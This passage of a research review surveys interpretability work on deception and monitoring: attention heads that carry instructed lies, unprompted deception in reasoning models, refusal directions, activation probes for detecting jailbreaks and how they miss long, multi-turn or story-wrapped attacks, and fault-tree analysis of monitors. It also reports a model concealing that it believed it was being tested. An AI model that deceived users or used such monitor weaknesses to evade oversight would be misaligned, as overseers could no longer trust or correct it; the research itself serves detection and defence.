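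They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time, but more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Setting the twelve heads to zero brought the error rate under the instruction to lie back to about its normal level. This measure is stricter than the lying score because only the probability of the correct answer counts as truth, so a garbled reply would have counted as a lie.

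The twelve heads are therefore a cut set for instructed lies on these questions. A smaller one may exist, because a greedy search never undoes a choice and can miss heads that compensate for each other.

Suppose heads x and y both pass on the instruction to lie, and either one is enough. Heads a, b and c then use the instruction to promote the false answer, and each supplies a third of the effect. Removing x or y alone changes nothing, while removing a, b or c alone reduces the lying by a third. The search therefore picks the cut set {a, b, c} and never finds the smaller one, {x, y}. Putting the chosen heads back one at a time wouldn't reveal the smaller set either, because x and y are not among them.

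The first round of the search tests every attention head alone, and the search could have stopped there if removing one head had been enough. It continued, so no head is a single point of failure for ordered lies across these questions, at least when researchers disable heads by setting them to zero. The smallest cut set of heads has between two and twelve members.

### How the truth direction turns around

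Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how the same Llama model represents truth while it is lying in *Representations in Motion*. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction for truth. They did this separately under honest and lying instructions, then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

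The directions that separate true statements from false ones under honest and lying prompts are nearly the same in the lower layers, once that separation has appeared. They diverge from about layer 9 and are almost opposite in the upper layers. Campbell and colleagues had seen signs of this in LLaMA-2. Some of their probes, trained to recognise true statements under an honest prompt, were about 90% accurate under a lying prompt in the lower layers. Above about layer 23, many probes did far worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 10%, because the signal had reversed. Both results suggest that the model first represents the truth in the usual way and then inverts that representation.

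Yang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing a head's output in honest runs with its average output in lying runs. Most heads had little effect alone. The most influential ones were in layers 13 to 15, consistent with the layers Huan and colleagues had identified. Patching as many as 30 of the most influential heads together moved both the answers and the truth direction towards those in the lying runs, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. An average over many statements contains little information about any one of them, so these heads probably carry the instruction to lie rather than a particular false answer.

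Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the turning direction causes the lie, since the heads could cause both. The experiment also tests only whether the heads are enough to produce lying, so the model might still lie without them. Removing the same heads from a lying run would test that, and would show whether they overlap with the twelve from the greedy search.

### Following an order or deceiving someone

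The sites in these studies may have little to do with deception. Huan and colleagues found that disabling components at the template tokens did little harm to honest answers, and concluded that the model uses those tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But the honest prompt contains no extra instruction to combine with the question. If an ablation keeps the instruction to lie from reaching the last token, the model may just answer the question, which would look like a return to honesty. A better comparison would use a harmless instruction that also changes the answer, such as telling the model to name the capital of a neighbouring country instead.

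Yang and colleagues' results favour this more general explanation. They asked the model which side of a table an object was on from the point of view of someone sitting opposite. The direction for left and right turned around much as the direction for truth had. They measured the largest drop in cosine similarity from a layer in the lower half of the model to one in the upper half. A drop of 2 would be a complete reversal, and the drop averaged 1.40 for the table task and 1.45 for lying. A detector based on this kind of turn could therefore raise a false alarm when a model was only taking someone else's point of view.

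The measure can mislead because it takes the largest of many possible drops, which will usually be above zero even in random data. The researchers also instructed the model to be sycophantic, meaning it should agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The drop was 1.16, but when they shuffled the true and false labels, they got a drop at least that large about 63% of the time. Their evidence that the direction turns in sycophancy is therefore much weaker than their evidence that it turns in lying.

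### Deception that the prompt doesn't request

Yang and colleagues also gave the model roles that made lying useful without ordering it. In one, the model was a car salesman who should do whatever he could to make the sale, and a customer asked about a rigged emissions test. The truth direction turned in these cases too. A classifier that used the activations' path through the layers to distinguish three kinds of response was 90% accurate on ordered lies. Without retraining, it was 68% accurate on role-play, compared with 33% for guessing. But the researchers patched heads only for ordered lies, so they didn't test whether the same heads matter in role-play.

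In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) patched four models during unprompted deception. The models write out their reasoning before they answer. The five scenarios, which include a bluffing card game and the sale of a car with hidden defects, give the models an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

They first looked for the point where deception became likely by cutting off the written reasoning after a given sentence, having the model continue from there 50 times, and counting how often it deceived. In 16% to 58% of deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points. On average, this sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. So a model that reasons at length may settle on deception long after the template tokens that precede its reply, and many runs have no single sentence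 where it clearly does so.

At each of these turning points, the researchers also sampled an honest continuation, then patched heads from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. They used only the card game to find the smallest group of top-ranked heads that, when patched, at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. The group had 8 heads (0.8% of the total) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 (8.3%) in GPT-OSS-20B. In the other four scenarios, patching the same heads lowered that probability by 31% to 77%, depending on the model, while patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

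This is the best evidence in these studies that a small group of heads matters for unrequested deception in more than one setting. It doesn't show that the heads are a cut set, because the test measures the probability of one sentence and the model could deceive using different words. The patched values also come from another sentence that the model might have written at the same point, so they may favour the sentence they came from over any alternative, honest or not. Merrill and Srivastava did find a smaller effect when they patched in values from deceptive sentences in unrelated runs, but a different deceptive sentence from the same point would have been a closer comparison.

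The researchers also tested one model as it wrote freely. When they pushed the chosen heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut, the rate of deception fell from 63% to 52%. The effect may be small partly because the model could still produce deceptive text once the push ended. Some responses counted as deceptive may not have been, since in a maze scenario the researchers counted any advice that wasn't on a shortest path.

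### What else the heads may do

Setting heads to zero to stop lies may also remove abilities that people want to keep. Huan and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam to check the effects of steering, a different intervention, but not the effects of setting the twelve heads to zero. They do give an example in which a model with 20 heads set to zero answered a question about Jeff Bezos correctly and fluently despite being told to make things up, but one answer is little evidence about the model's other abilities.

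*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows how such damage could go unnoticed. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that respond most differently to true and false statements also respond when a user asserts something false. Setting these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements by themselves hardly changed (69% to 70%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the damage.

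In Gemma-2-2B, six of the 15 heads most involved in lying when ordered to were also among the 15 most involved in sycophancy. Removing heads to stop a model from lying could therefore make it more willing to agree with a user's mistakes. However, Huan and colleagues removed different heads from a different model.

Pandey's results also suggest that small cut sets may be harder to find in larger models. In models with 70 billion parameters, patching the shared heads was enough to restore the original behaviour, but replacing their outputs with averages didn't reliably stop it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which is also the usual explanation for self-repair. The result for 46 heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat is consistent with this, because Campbell and colleagues replaced the signal for lying with one for honesty, whereas averaging only removes a signal that other heads may still supply.

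### One direction for refusal or several

According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in activation space appeared to mediate refusal. If so, refusal depends on much less than the full vector in a cell.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several that affect refusal largely independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to write hate speech and refusals to answer incomplete questions. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct.

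Even so, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more often, including when the request was harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. To explain this, Joad and colleagues propose that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that other features are specific to a topic or style. They also found that refusals for reasons other than safety depend partly on components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

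Having several directions makes refusal more robust only if the model still refuses after losing any one of them. They would then be backups for one another, like heads H1 and H2 in the four-site example. If refusal needs all of them, each is a single point of failure, like sites A and W.

The template tokens seem to matter for refusal too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last template token. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes a model treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse while still treating the request as harmless. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

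Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that many chat models rely too heavily on information collected at the template tokens when they make safety decisions, which leaves them open to jailbreaks. They suggest training models to depend less on those tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in models that reason before answering, a signal at the end of the prompt, before any visible reasoning, predicts whether the model will refuse. That result is a correlation, but it suggests that a detector there could catch many refusal decisions as they form. The same detector could be too early for the deception that Merrill and Srivastava studied, which often became likely only once the model was more than halfway through its reasoning.

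## Whether causally important sites make better monitors

Patching identifies sites that a behaviour depends on, but these may not be the sites where a detector can read a signal of that behaviour. This is because a model can hold information that it never uses, and can use information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between all the information a researcher could decode from a model's activations and the part that the model's later computations use. It cites two findings from 2021 showing that models can encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much the probed property matters to the model's behaviour.

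### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and to give that digit of N when written in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, each worth 15, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1 and zero for position 2. The formula is:

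$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

A model could find the answer by computing the power, dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. The researchers trained three ten-layer models from different random seeds. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

Linear probes suggested that the models did follow the steps. The digit position D comes last in the prompt, so its column can attend to N and B. In that column, one probe recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly at the lowest layer, and another explained 96% of the variance in the quotient $N/B^D$ at layer 2. A linear formula using only the raw values of N, B and D explained at most half the variance in any step.

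Patching showed that the models didn't use the quotient from that column. The output positions get information from the column through attention, so Darade and Thorat replaced only what attention reads there with values from a second prompt. When the second prompt had a different N, every answer stayed the same, even though the quotient had changed. A different B had no effect either. A different D switched 99.84% of the answers to those of the second prompt. The output positions therefore used the column only to determine which digit to report.

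The layer where a probe worked best also differed from the layer that mattered most. Accuracy was still 91% when the output positions could read the column only in the first two layers, before the quotient was most readable. Accuracy fell to 35% when they could read the column only in the first layer.

Probes also recovered the intermediate steps from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones, so part of the readable signal did not come from learning. Darade and Thorat suggest that some of the remaining signal is a by-product of the architecture. An MLP layer applies the same weights in every column, so a calculation that the model needs at the output positions may also run in other columns, where nothing uses the result.

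The finding is limited to small models trained for one task, and the patching covered one route. A separate search found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, but it didn't show how the model combines them there. The model may still do the division at that point.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in models that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the task, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. Because these are different kinds of intervention, the comparison is less direct than in the digit task, where the same patch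 either changed the answer or didn't.

In full-sized language models, information that a probe can read usually has some influence on the model's output, but the amount varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models tested. The directions the probes used also had a fairly strong influence on the words that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted, but they often had little influence in Qwen3 14B.

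### Sites the model uses that a probe reads poorly

The opposite mismatch, where a site is causally important but probes can recover little from it, is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to choose detector sites by patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tokens, on a counting task. Patching the object tokens in middle layers changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them had no effect.

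Llama's addition has a milder form of the same gap. A detector that relied on the logit lens would get nothing from the last token for several layers after that token began to determine the answer.

A poor reading doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026), which studies how models represent text from their training data, makes this explicit by giving each layer $\ell$ two scores. The first is the reduction in prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) when a probe can see the activations:

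$$D(\ell) = \text{error without the activations} - \text{error of a probe on layer } \ell$$

This is a lower bound on the information available at that layer. The second score, $U(\ell)$, measures how much of that information can be recovered by applying the model's own final matrix to the layer. The study calls this "used" information, but below the top layer the score measures only what can be read out. Only an intervention can show whether the model's answer depends on that information.

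### Why a detector may not need a cause

A probe on an unused by-product can be a good detector as long as the by-product reliably accompanies the behaviour, just as a smoke alarm works well even though smoke doesn't cause fires. In the digit task, a probe could monitor the quotient accurately from a column that plays no part in passing it on.

The risk is that the by-product and the behaviour may not occur together on new inputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes trained to recognise conversations in which a model's actions or answers could lead to serious harm. One probe flagged a harmless question from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the question. The probe relied on the word because it had often accompanied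 danger in the training data.

Monitoring a cut set prevents a different failure, in which the behaviour bypasses the monitored sites. But the probe may still read the wrong part of the activations at those sites, as with the diagonal direction in the interpretability illusion. A researcher can check this by removing the direction the probe reads and measuring whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the probe may still be useful, but the cut set gives no assurance that it will keep working.

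Detection also doesn't require a narrow bottleneck. A full row of the grid is a cut set for everything the model does, and a probe can read all of it with very little compute. Reading the row doesn't disturb the model's behaviours, although correcting all of it would disturb every one. A narrow site could still make detection less noisy, because there would be fewer irrelevant positions to search.

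### How researchers choose the layer

Most researchers choose the layer by trying several and comparing accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, after comparing probes at different layers by five-fold cross-validation on their training data. Average accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly, so a nearby layer would have done about as well.

Studies of deception and error report a similar curve. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly in the later layers. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but those on the smallest models did no better than guessing. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports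 at least 80% accuracy at detecting false statements on its natural-language benchmarks. That result uses the best layer for each model and dataset, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower if the layer had to be fixed in advance.

Boxo and colleagues also tested how many separate directions encode deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A detector can therefore read from many directions, but they can't all be bottlenecks, so high accuracy in one of them is little evidence of where the model decides to deceive.

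A layer that works well on one dataset can fail badly on another. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B and measured their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. On one dataset, a probe at layer 40 reached 0.936. A probe trained the same way at layer 20 reached only 0.109, so it usually scored lies lower than honest answers. Probes for truth showed a similar reversal when researchers told a model to lie, though the cause may be different.

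The study also measured how well probes transfer between datasets. Across six datasets, probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test dataset, they did worse than guessing. Cross-validation on a single dataset would not reveal this, because it tests the probe only on more data of the same kind.

A probe that ranks examples well can still miss most of the cases it is meant to flag. The layer-40 probe with an AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike the training data, but when they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%.

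At those rates, the probe would be hard to use if high-stakes conversations were rare. If 100 out of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

The two production systems with published designs didn't choose layers by causal importance either. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. None of this work shows whether a detector would have worked better at a site found by patching.

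A direct comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on the same data at a site chosen by patching and at one chosen for probe accuracy, then test both on new kinds of prompt. On prompts like the training data, the site chosen for accuracy should give the more accurate probe almost by definition. The site chosen by patching would be worth the extra work only if its probe lost less accuracy on the new prompts.

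### One position or many

The choice of token position can matter more than the choice of layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to turn a conversation into a single score. A probe that used only the last token consistently did badly. The best three methods all used every token: a plain average, an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

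Averaging was nearly useless for detecting cyberattacks hidden in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and set the alarm thresholds on short prompts too.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
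|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token for each of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Learned weights, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. If 900 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 899,100 score 0, the average is 0.01, even though the signal at the harmful tokens has not weakened.

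Taking the highest score avoids that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm over 900,000 tokens would be about 59%. Using the highest average over a short window reduces this risk, because one stray token can't set off the alarm unless its score is very high.

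The last row shows that a probe with learned weights can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, did nearly as well without training on long prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

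The best way to combine token positions depends on whether the signal is spread out or concentrated. Filler tokens are an extreme case of a spread-out signal, since only a probe on their average could read anything useful. A refusal signal at the template tokens is more concentrated. Patching could help by showing which positions carry a behaviour's information in each layer, and so which ones a detector can ignore. It would have to cover many kinds of prompt, because the monitor would miss any information that passed through an ignored position.

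### Probes in production

Anthropic's probe has to work while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues trained it to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it scores each token. Their training labels covered whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would make the probe score that text as harmful too. They therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike would not trigger an alert.

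The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every smaller selection of layers did worse.

Extra layers probably help by making the signal easier to read. They can't add coverage, because one complete row already contains everything that later layers receive. But a linear probe can detect only information that lies along a direction, and the layer where the signal does so may differ between attacks. That would explain why using more than one layer gave the best result in this comparison.

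Reading every layer still takes little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Probes usually work alongside a second monitor that needs more compute. In the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier made from a smaller Claude model. The final score combines the scores from both. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness, but no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and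 sending about 8% of prompts to a Gemini model produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Newer tools don't require the developer to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, so, like probes, they can pick up information that the model holds but doesn't use.

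Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). According to the update, better monitors that read activations directly are increasingly urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

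### A fault tree for the monitor

A monitor can also have single points of failure. We can find them by drawing a second fault tree with "the monitor misses the behaviour" as the top event. Suppose the only detector sits at site W, the bottleneck that every route passes through in the four-site example. If the detector fails to recognise the signal, nothing else will catch it, so the detector is a single point of failure for the monitor even though its site is well chosen. McKenzie and colleagues warn against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

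Adding detectors helps if they fail independently. If three detectors each miss 10% of cases and any one of them can raise the alarm, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But detectors often miss the same cases for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. With $C$ for the common cause and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the separate misses, the tree is:

$$F = C \lor (d_1 \land d_2 \land d_3)$$

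The common cause is a minimal cut set by itself, so the monitor has a single point of failure again, despite its three detectors.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of each part's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose each detector misses 10,000 of 100,000 cases of the behaviour, and a fifth of those misses have a common cause. All three detectors then miss the same 2,000 cases. Each misses another 8,000 of the remaining 98,000 independently, and about 53 of those cases are missed by all three. The monitor therefore misses about 2,053 cases, or 2%, which is about 20 times as many as if the detectors were independent.

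| Share of misses with a common cause | One detector | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.82% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.65% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.26% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

With a beta of 20%, adding a fourth detector barely reduces the misses, but halving beta nearly halves them. Someone with three detectors would therefore gain more from one that fails for different reasons than from another of the same kind.

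Prompt length was a common cause of missed attacks in the Gemini results. On short attacks, the plain-average probe missed 13.7% and the probe with learned weights missed 10.0%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about 1.4% of these attacks, which would make them useful backups for each other. On long attacks, they missed 99.1% and 87.9%, so at least 87% got past both, however their errors overlapped.

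Probes at different sites in the same model can also all miss the same harmful request. If the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, there may be no signal of harm at any site. A separate classifier that reads the text might detect the harm, but it can miss deception that appears only in the activations. Models or users may also adapt to a monitor they know about, which could make detectors that once failed on different inputs fail on the same ones.

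Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers fail differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the same attacks. The probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three detectors had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's score also blocked more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination. The agreement between rankings also isn't an estimate of beta, because it covers all the attacks and not only those that a detector missed. To estimate beta, a developer would need to count the attacks that got past every detector.

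How the detectors are connected also affects how much they miss. In a two-stage system, the second monitor usually sees only what the first passes on, so the behaviour escapes if either stage misses it (an OR gate). If the first stage misses 1% of cases and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 10.9%, more than either stage alone. The first stage is again a single point of failure. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for the first-stage probe, so that it passes on about 110 exchanges for each one the system flags.

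Developers accept the OR gate because it reduces false alarms and the computation needed. Detectors that run side by side involve the same trade-off. Suppose three independent detectors each miss 10% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| The alarm sounds if | Real cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the case | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two do | 2.8% | 0.03% |
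| All three do | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to agree misses far fewer cases and raises far fewer false alarms than using one detector. This also depends on the detectors making independent errors. If all three had learned to treat the word "emergency" as a sign of danger, the vote would still wrongly flag the food delivery.

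## Whether causally important sites make better places to intervene

Causal importance should matter more for corrections than for detection, because a correction has to change what the model does, while a detector only has to read a site. Most of the evidence comes from model editing, which replaces a fact a model has learned with another, and from unlearning, which tries to remove facts or skills. The results conflict, partly because adding an answer and removing one require different things of a site.

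### Tracing and editing compared

After locating facts with causal tracing, Meng and colleagues designed an editor called ROME that changes an MLP layer in the region they had found. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and also used ROME at each of those layers to install a false answer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability $p$ it achieved:

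$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

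ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects its failure at that layer, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied tracing's own set-up, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

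Their explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while an editor needs to know which weights can override it. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. The four-site example leads to a similar conclusion, because denoising can't identify which sites are indispensable. An editor can install a false answer without an indispensable site, through any route strong enough to outweigh the others. Erasing a fact requires a cut set, which causal tracing doesn't look for. The study covers short English prompts about facts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a closer relationship for other prompts or models.

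### Edits that work almost anywhere

Researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method chooses the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect.

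However, the method calculates each head's direction from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a weak signal also gets a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each group of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random groups often did too. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 matched the edit across all the heads, even though none of the 5 had a strong signal for truth.

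The original method chose its heads with probes instead of patching, so this isn't a direct test of causally important sites. It shows that a comparison between sites can be misleading unless the researcher tunes the intervention separately for each one. A trained edit can add new information to the residual stream that later layers use, even if the head did not previously contribute to the behaviour.

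The effect of such a write depends on its depth. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin added directions to the residual stream of a 12-layer model and measured the cosine similarity between each added direction and the resulting change at the top of the model. The similarity was only 0.11 for writes before the second layer, but reached about 0.8 for writes in the last third of the model. Early writes also affected other token positions more. The change at those positions was up to 40% as large as the change at the position written to, compared with 4% for writes at the last layer. The low similarity for early writes means that the later layers' responses make up most of the change, not that the writes have little effect.

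Oskin also installed associations of the form "after A, say B" in a single neuron that the model hardly used. The neuron's new input weights made it respond to token A, and its new output weights made the model more likely to predict token B. Where A occurred, B rose from 578th to first in the model's ranking of next tokens. Elsewhere its rank barely moved (778th to 782nd), and the model's average prediction error on other text rose by 0.25%. Getting B into the top ten this way increased prediction error by a fortieth as much as using a simplified version of ROME. Oskin calculated both sets of weights directly from the model's parameters, without causal tracing.

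This is an efficient way to add a path set, but it leaves everything the model used before in place. Someone trying to stop a behaviour therefore can't infer that removal will be easy just because installation was.

### Unlearning at a known location

Removing knowledge is a closer test of cut sets, but researchers don't normally know where a model stores a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models on questions about fictitious authors and taught them a tenth of the material by changing only the output weights of a randomly chosen tenth of the MLP neurons. They then tried to remove that material by changing either the same neurons or a different random tenth.

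Knowing the true location gave no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and two models, all differences in the balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge could have been due to chance (all p-values were above 0.3). In a separate test, random neurons gave a better balance than neurons chosen by three published localisation methods.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They planted invented people's personal details in randomly chosen individual weights of two models, using separate weights for the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept. An unlearning method restricted to the weights holding the details to be forgotten made the models forget them well and preserved most of their other abilities. Three existing methods mostly failed to target those weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the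 most precise of the three scored 0.515 on a measure of whether it had changed the right weights, where 0.5 is chance.

The difference was clearest when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten details. They retrained each model on other people's details, then asked it for each forgotten detail up to 200 times. Models treated with the method that used the location leaked the fewest email addresses, though the best existing method worked equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers.

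The two studies may not contradict each other. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting only during unlearning, so the true location could still affect whether the knowledge returns. However, the main comparison in *LACUNA* doesn't include a random set of weights of the same size, so part of the advantage could come from changing fewer weights. Running the retraining attack on both of Lee and colleagues' regions would help show whether the location matters. In both studies, the researchers also forced the knowledge into a chosen location, and ordinary training may spread it more widely.

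Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts, either in a model's original weights or in a small set of added weights. Their score identified the location almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. But unlearning worked better in the added weights for 35 of the 36 facts, so the location matched the better place for only 17. That match rate mainly reflects how many facts the researchers planted in the added weights. As with GPT-J, the best place to intervene hardly depended on where the individual fact was.

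### Targeting the source of a fact

The strongest reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing identifies the wrong sites. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact about a subject from the later components that turn it into an answer. It argues that methods which measure only the output tend to find the later components.

They tested this by editing three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to associate athletes with different sports. They found the lookup layers by training probes to see where the athlete's sport quickly became readable. For a broader set of facts, they traced paths backwards from the components that produce the answer. They then retrained only the chosen components, keeping the number of retrained weights about equal across most of the methods they compared.

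All the edits used prompts in which the model completes a sentence. When Guo and colleagues asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the other edited models, by a margin of more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

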